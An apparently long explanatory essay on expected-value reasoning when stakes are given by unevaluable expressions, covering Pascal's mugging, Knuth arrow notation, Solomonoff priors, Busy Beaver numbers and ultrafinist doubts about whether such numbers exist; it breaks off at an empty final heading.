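# Expected-value reasoning when the mathematics itself is uncertain: credences about mathematical facts and stakes too large to evaluate

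## What an expected-value calculation takes for granted

In decision theory, the expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. To calculate it, the reasoner lists the possible results, puts a number on how good each would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. The usual advice is to choose the action with the highest total. Gamblers and insurers have long worked this way, and much of the modern theory of rational choice starts from the same sum.

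The expected-value sum is hard to carry out when the reasoner is unsure about a piece of mathematics, which ordinary probability theory treats as already known. It is also hard when the payoff is given as an expression, such as 3↑↑↑3, for a number too large for anyone to write out in digits.

A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A *utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the purpose of choosing, and it is *unbounded* if it has no upper limit. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. After the entry fee, the player is either two dollars up or one dollar down, so the expected value is 2 × 1/2 + (−1) × 1/2 = 1/2, which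 is higher than the 0 from staying out.

The same calculation applies to extreme probabilities and stakes. Suppose a project has one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^30 lives, and otherwise has no effect. One in 10^20 is roughly the chance of correctly calling sixty-six coin tosses in a row. The project's expected value is 10^−20 × 10^30 = 10^10 lives, or ten billion, which is more than the present population of the Earth. For a reasoner who counts every life equally and puts no ceiling on the total, that is ten thousand times the value of a project that saves a million people for certain.

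That calculation rests on several assumptions. The payoff has to be a definite number. The credences have to fit together. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, require that the hypotheses exclude one another and that their probabilities add up to one. The sum of the payoffs weighted by their credences must have a definite value, which is guaranteed with two outcomes but not with infinitely many. The mathematics also has to be certain. Rathmanner and Hutter write that a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them on evidence, should hold nothing at exactly 0 or 1 apart from contradictions and tautologies. That exception is broad, because in the standard theory whatever follows logically from things the reasoner is certain of also gets credence 1, including the results of calculations nobody has done. This idealisation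 is called *logical omniscience*. Real reasoners are unsure of some things that follow from what they know, a condition known as *logical uncertainty*.

### Small expressions, enormous numbers

The usual notation for very large payoffs comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Multiplication is repeated addition, and taking powers is repeated multiplication. Knuth (1976) extended this pattern in *Mathematics and Computer Science*. One arrow is an ordinary power, so x↑n means n copies of x multiplied together. Two arrows repeat the single arrow, so x↑↑n is x↑(x↑(…↑x)) with n copies of x, a "tower" of powers n levels high. In general, an expression with k arrows expands into n copies of x with k − 1 arrows between neighbouring copies, evaluated from right to left.

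| Expression | Unwinds to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3↑3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 | 3↑(3↑3) = 3↑27 | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑(3↑↑3) | a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 | 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3) | term number 3↑↑↑3 in the sequence 3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑(3↑↑3), … |

In the sequence on the last line, each term is the height of the next tower.

A tower of five threes is already too large to write out in full. A tower of four, 3↑↑4, has about 3.6 trillion digits, which would fit on one large hard disk. For a tower of five, the *count* of the digits is about 3.6 trillion digits long. Knuth imagined a cube 40 billion light years on a side, big enough to hold the universe as then known, and filled it with cubes smaller than a proton; fewer than 10^125 of them fit. Kornai's *Explicit Finitism* cites a physical estimate that the universe could store at most 10^120 bits. The number of digits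 in a tower of five threes exceeds both figures, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. Even so, Knuth remarked of the still larger 10↑↑↑↑3 that almost all finite numbers are larger.

A *numeral* is a standard written form of a number, such as its decimal digits or a row of strokes. Evaluating an expression means applying rules like the ones above until none applies. The result is the expression's *normal form*, which in arithmetic is a numeral. For example, 3↑↑3 becomes 3↑(3↑3), then 3↑27, and finally 7,625,597,484,987. The same rules apply to 3↑↑↑3, and according to ordinary mathematics they also lead to a numeral after finitely many steps, but no physical process could take all those steps. Expressions like this are called *unnormalizable* here.

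The word has two other senses that are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, the evaluation never ends, even with unlimited time and paper. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a program that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first one that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, whereas a program that evaluates 3↑↑↑3 would halt after finitely many steps.

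Probabilists "normalize" a set of weights by dividing each one by the total, so that the results add up to one. This is impossible if every whole number has a weight of 1, because the total is infinite. The problem comes from the weights, regardless of whether anyone can finish writing a numeral.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known case of a stake like this is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars. He claims, without evidence, that our world is a simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. If he doesn't get the money, he says, he will use those powers to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

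Nearly everyone would keep the five dollars. The expected-value sum does not obviously agree. Write p for the credence that those people die if the stranger gets nothing, and q for the credence that they die if he gets the money. Paying then saves (p − q) × 3↑↑↑↑3 lives in expectation. Both credences are minute, and so is the gap between them. But unless they cancel exactly, or the gap is itself about as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large, the product dwarfs five dollars and everything else the reasoner cares about. (If q is the larger of the two, the same arithmetic forbids paying, just as overwhelmingly.)

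A sceptic can believe a threat less as its stake grows, but Yudkowsky argues that one well-known way of setting credences does not let them shrink nearly enough. Following his argument requires a measure of how complicated a claim is.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program for the random number has to contain the digits themselves. For any two programming languages, the complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

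Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define a *prior*, meaning the credences a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. If a general-purpose computer is fed bits chosen by coin toss, a given program of L bits has probability 2^−L, and the prior probability of an output is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that print it. The first version failed because, as Bédard shows, the total was infinite. A program that ignores whatever follows its own instructions has 2^n continuations of length n, each with 2^−n of the original weight, so every length adds the original weight again and the sum is unnormalizable in the probabilist's sense. The repair was to admit only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The total is then at most 1, and the prior probability of any output is 2^−K to within a constant factor, where K is the output's complexity,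 so each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability.

Now apply this to the mugger. His story has an expensive part, the magic and the world outside our own. Yudkowsky grants that its complexity is far greater than the few English words suggest. Suppose it costs c bits. The remaining part is the number of victims, and here all the program needs is k, the number of arrows between the two 3s. Bédard gives a simple code that marks its own end and spends 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 bits on a whole number k (the brackets mean "round down"). There may be a shorter program for the whole story, but there is certainly this one, so up to a constant factor the prior is no smaller than

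2^−(c + 2 log₂ k + 1) = 2^−c / (2k²).

As k grows, this lower bound on the probability falls like 1/k², while the stake grows from 3↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑↑3. In this code the numbers 4 and 5 both take five bits, so a mugger can add a fifth arrow without lowering the bound.

The constant c does not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky suggests multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a number written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters (a few million), then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑4 by a number that small would remove only about one in a million of its digits, and 3↑↑4 is itself negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

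The trouble comes from stakes with short descriptions. A typical thousand-digit number has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program for it is about as long as the number. Its prior is therefore around 1 in 10^1000 or less, and the product of stake and probability stays modest. Scott Aaronson, in an essay on contests to name the biggest number, observes that systems of notation differ dramatically in which numbers they can express *concisely*, and the arrows can express enormous numbers in a few symbols. Solomonoff's prior decreases with a program's length but doesn't depend on its running time or memory, so a stake given by a short unnormalizable expression gets a relatively high prior even though no one can evaluate it.

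Yudkowsky did not claim to have a solution. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. His practical worry was about an artificial reasoner that did the calculation as instructed and had no instinct to dismiss the result as absurd. Others have mostly proposed either lowering the probability further or changing the decision rule.

The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument for belief in God, where the prize is infinite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, any positive probability p gives ∞ × p = ∞, so betting on God is the better choice however small p is. One standard reply, that infinite utility makes no sense, doesn't help against the mugger, because the mugger's threat is finite.

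### Three things to be unsure about

Someone who says "I give that one chance in 10^20" may be expressing several doubts at once. Different versions of Pascal's mugging can separate these doubts.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the case as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. The mugger wants a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's credence that he will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, less the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Anyone can write these numbers down and check the multiplication. The only uncertainty is about what the world is like, specifically whether this man has magic powers and keeps his promises, and evidence about him would bear on that in the ordinary way.

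An expected-value calculation takes the mathematical facts for granted. Suppose the mugger instead threatens to kill one person for each whole number up to the first even number that violates Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody if the conjecture is true. Even if we trust him completely, we don't know whether the stake is zero or some gigantic number. A proof would tell us, but investigating the mugger would not. The standard theory has no place for this doubt because it assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, who already has credence 0 or 1 in the conjecture. Ordinary arithmetic mistakes are another source of uncertainty about the mathematics. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to the dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

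An expected-value calculation assumes that the expression for the stake names a number, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 victims this can be questioned. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026) raises the question about a much smaller expression, Skewes' number, e^(e^(e^79)), which nobody has managed to write in decimal form, and suggests that perhaps it is not a number at all. *Ultrafinitism* is the view that only numbers one could actually count to or write out exist, or that questions about far larger ones may have no determinate answer. Most mathematicians reject it. But if it were right, the calculation would fail before any question of probability arose, because there would be nothing to multiply the credence by. Evidence about the mugger wouldn't settle whether the number exists, and neither would a proof in ordinary arithmetic, which assumes that every such expression has a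 value.

Combining all three doubts into a single small credence hides which of them makes it small. It also assumes an answer to the last doubt, because a small credence is useful only if there is a payoff to multiply it by. It is better to work through the calculation in order: reading the stake, asking whether it is a determinate number, assigning credences to the mathematical claims, taking the expectation, checking that it exists, and deciding how to choose if it does not. The following sections take these steps in turn, beginning with how much anyone can find out about a number like 3↑↑↑↑3 without evaluating it.

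## Evaluating and comparing expressions for very large numbers

Nobody can write out 3↑↑↑3 in digits, but some questions about it have short answers. Its last digit is 7, and it is larger than a power tower of a trillion tens. Its first digit is unknown, and nobody has a workable way to find it. An expected-value calculation mostly requires knowing which of two stakes is larger, and this is one of the easier things to determine for arrow expressions.

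### Where the rewriting stops

Googology Wiki, an online reference on very large numbers, gives the arrow rules in a form that a computer can follow. With ↑ⁿ standing for n arrows in a row, they are:

- a↑b → a × a × … × a, with b copies of a
- a↑ⁿ1 → a
- a↑ⁿb → a↑ⁿ⁻¹(a↑ⁿ(b − 1)), when n and b are both greater than 1

Applied to 3↑↑↑3, the rules give

3↑↑↑3 → 3↑↑(3↑↑↑2) → 3↑↑(3↑↑(3↑↑↑1)) → 3↑↑(3↑↑3)

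The part in brackets is the 3↑↑3 evaluated earlier, so this becomes 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987. Each further step puts another "3↑" at the front and lowers the remaining height by one. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need a little over two hours to turn the expression into a row of 7.6 trillion threes, which would fit on a large hard disk.

The difficulty starts with the multiplication, which has to begin at the top of the tower of threes. The first power is 27, the second is 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is 3↑↑4, which has 3.6 trillion digits. The fourth has more digits than the universe could store, so evaluation stops with 7,625,597,484,983 threes left.

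The evaluation of 3↑↑↑↑3 stops much earlier. The first steps give 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). Expanding that into double arrows would produce a row of 3↑↑↑3 threes, which is too long for anyone to write out, so nobody could reach the multiplication.

### Which of two towers is larger

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. It is roughly how many digits the number has. Larger numbers have larger logarithms, so comparing the logarithms of two power towers shows which tower is larger.

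Comparing base-10 logarithms shows that 3↑↑4 is larger than 10↑↑3. The first number is 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987. The logarithm of 3 is about 0.477, so the logarithm of 3↑↑4 is 0.477 times that exponent, or about 3.6 × 10^12. The second number is 10 to the power 10^10, so its logarithm is 10^10. This means 3↑↑4 has more than 360 times as many digits as 10↑↑3.

For taller towers, the same step removes one level at a time. Comparing 3↑↑5 with 10↑↑4 reduces to comparing 0.477 × 3↑↑4 with 10↑↑3, and the factor of 0.477 is far too small to change which is larger. A tower of threes is therefore always larger than a tower of tens that is one level shorter, and it is smaller than a tower of tens of the same height. So 3↑↑↑3 lies between 10↑↑7,625,597,484,986 and 10↑↑7,625,597,484,987.

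Small probabilities make even less difference to stakes this large, as the mugger's case suggested. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, jokes that 10↑↑10,000,000 grains of sand could fill about 10↑↑10,000,000 copies of the observable universe. Multiplying a stake by a credence of one in 10^20 only subtracts 20 from its base-10 logarithm, so 10^−20 × 3↑↑↑3 lies between the same two towers of tens as 3↑↑↑3.

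Comparison is also possible for expressions with a less regular structure. *Power Circuits, Exponential Algebra, and Time Complexity* (2010) represents whole numbers as compact networks of nested exponentials and gives a procedure that compares two such numbers without writing out their binary digits. Its running time grows at most as the cube of the networks' size, however large the numbers are.

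### Last digits and first digits

The powers of 3 are 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and so on. Their last digits run 3, 9, 7, 1 and then repeat, so the last digit of 3^m depends only on the remainder when m is divided by 4.

The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, so it equals 3^m, where m is a tower one level shorter. The last digits of successive powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so the last digit of 3^m depends on the remainder when m is divided by 4. That remainder is 3 for any odd power of 3, and m is an odd power of 3 because its own exponent is a product of threes, which is always odd. The last digit of 3↑↑↑3 is therefore the third in the cycle, 7.

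The last *two* digits of powers of 3 repeat every 20 powers. The same reasoning shows that m leaves a remainder of 7 on division by 20, and 3^7 = 2,187, so 3↑↑↑3 ends in 87. The argument doesn't depend on the tower's exact height, so 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of people Yudkowsky's mugger threatens, also ends in 87.

The first digit depends on the part of the logarithm after the decimal point. For 3↑↑4, multiplying the 13-digit exponent by the logarithm of 3, taken to about 20 decimal places, leaves several reliable decimals. The result is about 3,638,334,640,024.0997, and 10^0.0997 is about 1.258, so 3↑↑4 begins with a 1. For 3↑↑5, the exponent has 3.6 trillion digits, and the logarithm of 3 would be needed to slightly more places than that, which is perhaps within reach of a record-breaking computation. For 3↑↑6, it would be needed to more places than the universe could store, and 3↑↑↑3 has trillions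 more levels of exponents.

There is no proof that a shortcut is impossible. But the shortcut for the last digit works because all but a remainder of the exponent drops out, and at the other end of the number every digit of the exponent counts. (A reasoner can still have credences about the nine candidates, a matter for later.)

We can sometimes estimate a number's size without knowing whether it is an integer. The logician Joel David Hamkins gives the example of e^(e^(e^79)), the Skewes' number mentioned earlier, where e is the constant 2.718…. Taking logarithms twice shows that it lies between 3↑↑5 and 3↑↑6. It would be an astonishing coincidence if it were an integer, but checking directly would require its digits after the decimal point, and the *count* of the digits before the point is itself about 10^34 digits long. The known theorems don't settle the question either. Lindemann proved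 in 1882 that e^79 is not an integer, nor the solution of any polynomial equation with integer coefficients. His theorem applies only when the exponent does solve such an equation, so it doesn't cover e^(e^79) or the full tower. Schanuel's conjecture, a much stronger and still unproved statement, would imply that the tower is not an integer.

If a mugger threatened e^(e^(e^79)) people, we could rank that number against others by size, but it might not be a whole number. Rounding it up would not change the decision.

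### Numbers without a recipe

Anyone who followed the rules of an arrow expression for long enough would arrive at its digits. Mathematicians can also define whole numbers without giving rules for computing them. The best-studied examples come from the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962.

A *Turing machine* is a very simple computer. It has a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, and a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of all 0s.

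The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with that running time in 1989, but it took until 2024 to show that no other five-state machine halts later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which was verified with the Coq proof assistant. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Thirteen machines needed individual arguments, including one that runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop.

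Mathematicians know only lower bounds for BB(6). Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the record running time rose from a number with nearly 3,000 digits in 2007 to a tower of fifteen tens in 2022. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that runs for more than 10↑↑10,000,000 steps, and nine days later found another that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5. Printed as a line of tens, the first tower would be about 25 miles long, while the second would be too long to fit in the universe.

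Proving such running times can require working out remainders, because these machines typically compute a large number, then halt or continue depending on its remainder when divided by some small number. Shawn Ligocki, a software engineer who has held the record, explains in a comment on Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* that his analysis of the 2022 champion needed Euler's totient theorem, which gives an interval at which the remainders of successive powers repeat.

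BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the second machine of June 2025 as still the champion in autumn 2026, with a sharper lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. (10↑↑8.10 lies between towers of eight and nine tens.) Comparing tower heights shows that BB(6) is larger than 3↑↑↑3 and also 3↑↑↑4. Nobody knows whether it is larger than 3↑↑↑↑3. Settling this would take either a better champion or an upper bound, and an upper bound would have to account for every undecided machine, of which there were 1,303 at the end of October 2026. One of them, Antihydra, almost certainly never halts, but proving it seems to require progress on a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about whole numbers.

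### Why no algorithm gives a ceiling

No program can compute, for every n, a number f(n) at least as large as BB(n), even if wild overestimates are allowed. If one could, we could run any n-state machine for f(n) steps and know that if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. That would solve the halting problem, the task of telling which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all cases. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, states the result as a theorem about any upper bound, so 3↑ⁿ3, like any other computable formula, must be smaller than BB(n) for some n.

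Anyone can compute lower bounds on BB(n), however, by running all the n-state machines side by side and recording the longest time taken by one that has halted. The record eventually reaches BB(n), but nothing in the process shows when it has. Aaronson's survey of the busy beaver function lists as open whether any algorithm can tell, given n, if BB(n) is even or odd.

These results concern the whole function. For any single n, BB(n) is a specific integer, so some program prints it. The difficulty is knowing which program does, and for some n the standard axioms are not enough to identify it.

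Those axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. In a reply to a reader, Aaronson explains the argument using a machine that works through every theorem of ZF and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If the machine has n states and ZF could prove the value of BB(n), then ZF could also prove that the machine runs for more than BB(n) steps, and therefore forever. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent theory of this kind by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

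The hard part is making the machine small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record had fallen to 432 by August 2025 and to 215 by 21 October 2026. Assuming ZF is sound, it therefore cannot settle BB(n) once n reaches some threshold between 6 and 215. Aaronson once conjectured that this threshold is at most 20, and after the 2025 record he wondered whether it might be 7, 8 or 9.

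Michel (2009), in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, adds that if ZF can't prove the value of BB(n), it can't prove any explicit upper bound on BB(n) either, because one could run every n-state machine for that many steps and find BB(n). For a stake of this kind, this means that ZF can prove that BB(215) exists and exceeds 3↑↑↑↑3, but can't prove that it is below any particular number.

Even an uncomputable number can be an upper bound on another number. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that carries out the search described earlier for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Any counterexample it finds must be smaller than BB(25), so the stake in the mugger's Goldbach threat is either zero or some number below BB(25).

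### What counts as naming a number

In 2007 the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo held a Big Number Duel at MIT, in which they took turns naming larger numbers. Oxford University Press' *Really big numbers* (2017) compares the task to uniquely describing the biggest possible whole number on one sheet of paper. Rayo won, and the later, more careful version of his winning entry is the smallest number bigger than every finite number that an expression of first-order set theory with at most a googol (10^100) symbols can name.

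First-order set theory is a formal language that uses "not", "and" and "there is" to combine two kinds of basic statement, that one set is a member of another and that two sets are the same. An expression names a number if it is true of that number and nothing else. The arrows and the Busy Beaver function can both be defined in this language with far fewer than a googol symbols, so Rayo's number is larger than BB(3↑↑↑↑3).

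Aaronson does not accept that Rayo's number is well defined. Unlike the question of whether a machine halts, which is about finite steps, the question of whether an expression of set theory is true of a number can depend on which infinite sets "really exist". Mathematicians disagree about whether there is an answer to which sets really exist, and Rayo himself has noted that someone who thinks there is none may reject his definition.

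In *Naming the largest number*, Simmons (2018) asks what a fair contest would have to accept as a valid name. If the judges fix a precise language in advance, the best entry uses brute force to exploit every symbol allowed, and whoever can physically write the most wins. A player can beat that entry by going outside the language to describe "the largest number nameable in that language with n symbols", which is essentially what Rayo did with the language of set theory.

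Suppose Alice and Bob compete to name the larger number, and the judges accept only algorithms that eventually halt and print a number. Alice can choose a system of axioms and enter a program whose output is at least as large as that of every algorithm the system can prove to halt with a proof of at most 10^100 symbols. If Bob's reasons for thinking that his own entry halts fit into such a proof, Alice wins. But nobody could prove within her system, in any realistic time, that her program halts. To conclude that it does, she has to trust a stronger system that assumes the first is valid.

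Simmons conjectures that the best strategy in any precise contest is one of these two, but the only argument given is the lack of counterexamples. The drawback of the axiomatic strategy seems harder to dispute. More powerful axioms name larger numbers but are less plausible, so the entries that would win if valid are also the least likely to be valid. A mugger who keeps raising the stake just by defining larger numbers faces the same trade-off. Adding an arrow requires his victim to accept almost nothing new, but moving from arrows to Rayo's number requires the victim to accept much more about sets.

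### Sorting a stake before using it

Before multiplying a stake by anything, it therefore helps to ask whether there is a procedure for computing it, whether it can be ranked against the other stakes in the decision, or whether there is only a definition. Suppose a reasoner finds two muggers equally believable and can buy off only one. If the first threatens 3↑↑↑3 people and the second 3↑↑↑4, she should pay the second, because his number is a taller tower of 3s. If the second threatens BB(6) people instead, she can still rank the threats without a procedure for computing BB(6), because its proved lower bound is above 3↑↑↑3.

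If she must choose between BB(6) and 3↑↑↑↑3, she first needs a credence about a mathematical fact. On the ordinary view of mathematics, one of these numbers is larger, but nobody knows which. She would be in the same position with BB(215) and a sufficiently large arrow expression, even if she knew every theorem of ZF. Rayo's number would be larger than all of these, but only if its definition picks out a single number, and comparing sizes cannot establish that.

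## Whether an expression nobody can evaluate denotes a number

Rayo's number is open to doubt because its definition depends on which infinite sets exist. An arrow expression comes with rules for evaluating it, and most mathematicians think these rules are enough to determine the number. On their view, nobody could carry out all the steps only because people and computers are limited.

A few mathematicians and philosophers disagree. They ask how anyone knows the steps would end, when the only way to say how many there are is to write another expression of the same kind.

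### Construction in principle and in practice

The logician Paul Bernays raised the issue in a lecture he published in 1935, with 67^(257^729) as his example. Writing down how many digits this number has would take more than 1,700 digits. Bernays was discussing intuitionism, a school that accepts a mathematical object only if somebody could construct it. Intuitionists accept Bernays's number because it could be constructed in principle. But their reasons for demanding a construction seem to apply equally well to demanding one that people can carry out in practice, and 67^(257^729) is far too large for that.

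Haniková (2026), in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, notes that when Bernays observed how few finite numbers anyone can actually generate, he wasn't trying to undermine intuitionism or to recommend anything stricter. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had earlier used the same observation to defend his realism about sets.

Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, a Soviet mathematician, poet and dissident, recommended a stricter standard. He called a number *feasible* if one can count up to it. Zero is feasible, and if n is feasible then so is n + 1, but 10^12 is not. (At one number per second, counting that far would take almost 32,000 years.) Even 3↑↑3, which has only thirteen digits, is not feasible.

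These claims look inconsistent, since adding 1 to 0 a trillion times gives 10^12. Yessenin-Volpin answered that nobody can add 1 a trillion times. As Haniková explains, he treated feasibility as an empirical notion, so mathematical induction need not apply to it. (Induction is the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.) He also held that there is more than one series of natural numbers, and that the feasible numbers form one series while 10^12 belongs to another, longer one. He allowed mathematicians to identify members of one series with members of the other, but wanted them to state the rules for doing so.

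*A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism* (Hamkins 2025) quotes the logician Harvey Friedman's account of asking Yessenin-Volpin where in the list 2^1, 2^2, …, 2^100 the numbers stop being real. Asked about 2^1, Yessenin-Volpin said almost at once that it was real. He said the same of 2^2 after a perceptible delay, and of 2^3 after a longer one. Friedman realised that the delay would grow in proportion to the number. If the answer for 2^1 took a second, the answer for 2^31 would take 34 years.

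This lets Yessenin-Volpin avoid naming a last number. But it measures every number by the time needed to count to it, and there are quicker ways to specify a number. In decimal, 2^100 has only 31 digits, and a schoolchild could work out its remainder when divided by 7.

### Strokes and digits

David Isles put the question in the title of a 1992 paper, *What evidence is there that 2^65536 is a natural number?* In arrow notation this number is 2↑↑5. It can be written in decimal, where its 19,729 digits would fill seven or eight pages, but in practice it can't be written as a row of strokes, because the universe has no room for that many. According to Haniková, Walter Dean (2018) describes one of the weakest systems of arithmetic, which does not prove that numbers in strokes and numbers in binary match up one to one.

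In *Questioning Articles of Faith*, Isles (2004) restates his argument using expressions built from strokes, addition, multiplication and powers. The textbook proof that every such expression equals a row of strokes has three stages, each using induction. For addition, the number added on has to be a row of strokes, because the induction is on that number, but the other number and the total can stay as unevaluated expressions. Multiplication adds the same number repeatedly, so both factors have to be rows of strokes, although the running total can still be an expression. Taking powers means multiplying repeatedly, with the running product as one of the factors. The third stage therefore requires every product to be a row of strokes, which the second stage hasn't shown if totals can be unevaluated expressions.

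On the standard reading, the variables stand for numerals throughout, and most mathematicians accept all three proofs. Isles doesn't, because he wants independent evidence that induction leads only to true conclusions on that reading. He sees no way to get it, since checking the conclusions would require already knowing that sums, products and powers of numerals are numerals. He therefore thinks the third proof fails to show that every power of numerals is a numeral.

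Isles also counts the steps his rules take when numbers are written as strokes. Working out 10 × 3 takes at most 23 steps, fewer than the result, 30. Working out 10^3 takes up to 1,013 steps, more than the result, 1,000. So to be sure that the evaluation of a power will finish, a person must already believe in a number larger than the power. Isles doesn't know whether a better bound on the steps exists.

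One reviewer of *What evidence is there that 2^65536 is a natural number?* thought the question was a waste of time. In the reviewer's experience, science raises many rewarding questions about large numbers, but whether a familiar expression has a value isn't one of them, and people need a suitable notation instead. The review's best example is a 1969 paper by Alan Baker and Harold Davenport, who used a bound of about 3^(10^487) to help settle a problem of Diophantus completely. Earlier theorems had shown only that there were finitely many solutions. A sceptic can reply that Baker and Davenport manipulated a short expression and never needed the number itself. That may be right, but the sceptic still has to explain why manipulating the expression gives correct answers about small numbers.

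### Why exponentiation is different

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, thought the trouble lay in induction itself. The usual justification for induction is that we can start from 0 and apply the step from n to n + 1 as many times as necessary. In *Outline*, he objects that this works only for numerals. If somebody has written down a numeral, we can write out the steps one by one and don't need induction. To extend the conclusion to all *numbers*, we have to assume that every number has a numeral.

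Nelson then worked out how much arithmetic can be done without that assumption. *Exponentiation goes wrong first*, an online summary of his argument, begins with *counting numbers*, the numbers one can reach from 0 by adding 1. Without induction, we cannot prove that the sum of two counting numbers is a counting number. To avoid this problem, Nelson defines a stricter class, calling x *additionable* if y + x is a counting number whenever y is.

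Suppose a and b are additionable and y is a counting number. Then y + a is a counting number, and so is (y + a) + b. Addition is associative, meaning that the position of the brackets doesn't matter, so y + (a + b) is the same number. That makes a + b additionable. (Without induction, the associative law needs an argument too, but a similar move to a stricter class supplies it.)

Multiplication works the same way. Nelson calls x *multiplicable* if y × x is additionable whenever y is. Because multiplication is associative, the product of two multiplicable numbers is multiplicable. Their sum is also multiplicable. He can therefore add and multiply numbers in this class without limit, and he doesn't have to assume full induction.

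The next step is to call x *exponentiable* if y↑x is multiplicable whenever y is. If a and b are exponentiable, then (y↑a)↑b is multiplicable whenever y is. But showing that a↑b is exponentiable requires y↑(a↑b) to be multiplicable, and exponentiation isn't associative: (2↑2)↑3 is 64, while 2↑(2↑3) is 256. Any particular numeral can still be proved exponentiable, but the argument lacks a proof that the class is closed under exponentiation, which is needed to handle exponential towers of any height.

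The ordinary proof that towers reduce to numerals uses induction. Nelson considers this circular, because the number of times one must apply the rules can itself be written only as a tower.

Work in computer science suggests that the boundary between multiplication and exponentiation isn't an accident of Nelson's definitions. Nelson cites a theorem of Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook, which Daniel Leivant later put in a more elegant form. If recursive definitions may count only along numbers whose construction is already complete, they can define exactly the functions computable in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Exponentiation falls outside this class because 2^n has about n binary digits, and n can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write n.

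*Feasible constructivism* (2026) turns this into the philosophical position that an arithmetical construction is valid exactly when it runs in polynomial time. This standard is clear for functions, but it doesn't settle whether 3↑↑↑3 denotes a number, because polynomial time describes how a general procedure's running time grows with its input, and a single expression has only one running time.

Nelson's argument shows that belief in towers depends on induction, but it does not show that the belief is false. He tried to show that in September 2011, when he announced a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. Quanta Magazine reports that other mathematicians quickly debunked the proof.

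A proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent may not reassure someone like Nelson, because that statement covers proofs of every length, including lengths that he doubts make sense. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a weaker statement, that no contradiction has a proof shorter than n symbols, for some n near the limit of what is feasible. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in the weak systems such a sceptic might accept, any proof of this weaker statement would be much longer than n symbols, and therefore much longer than any proof of a contradiction that it rules out.

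The charge of circularity also applies to the ultrafinitists. Hamkins points out that if they use only feasible terms and feasible proofs to set up a theory of feasible numbers, they need to know what "feasible" means before defining it. But ordinary logicians similarly assume quite a lot of arithmetic about formulas and proofs to state the axioms of arithmetic. Hamkins thinks this part of the dispute is at a standstill.

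### How long a contradiction takes

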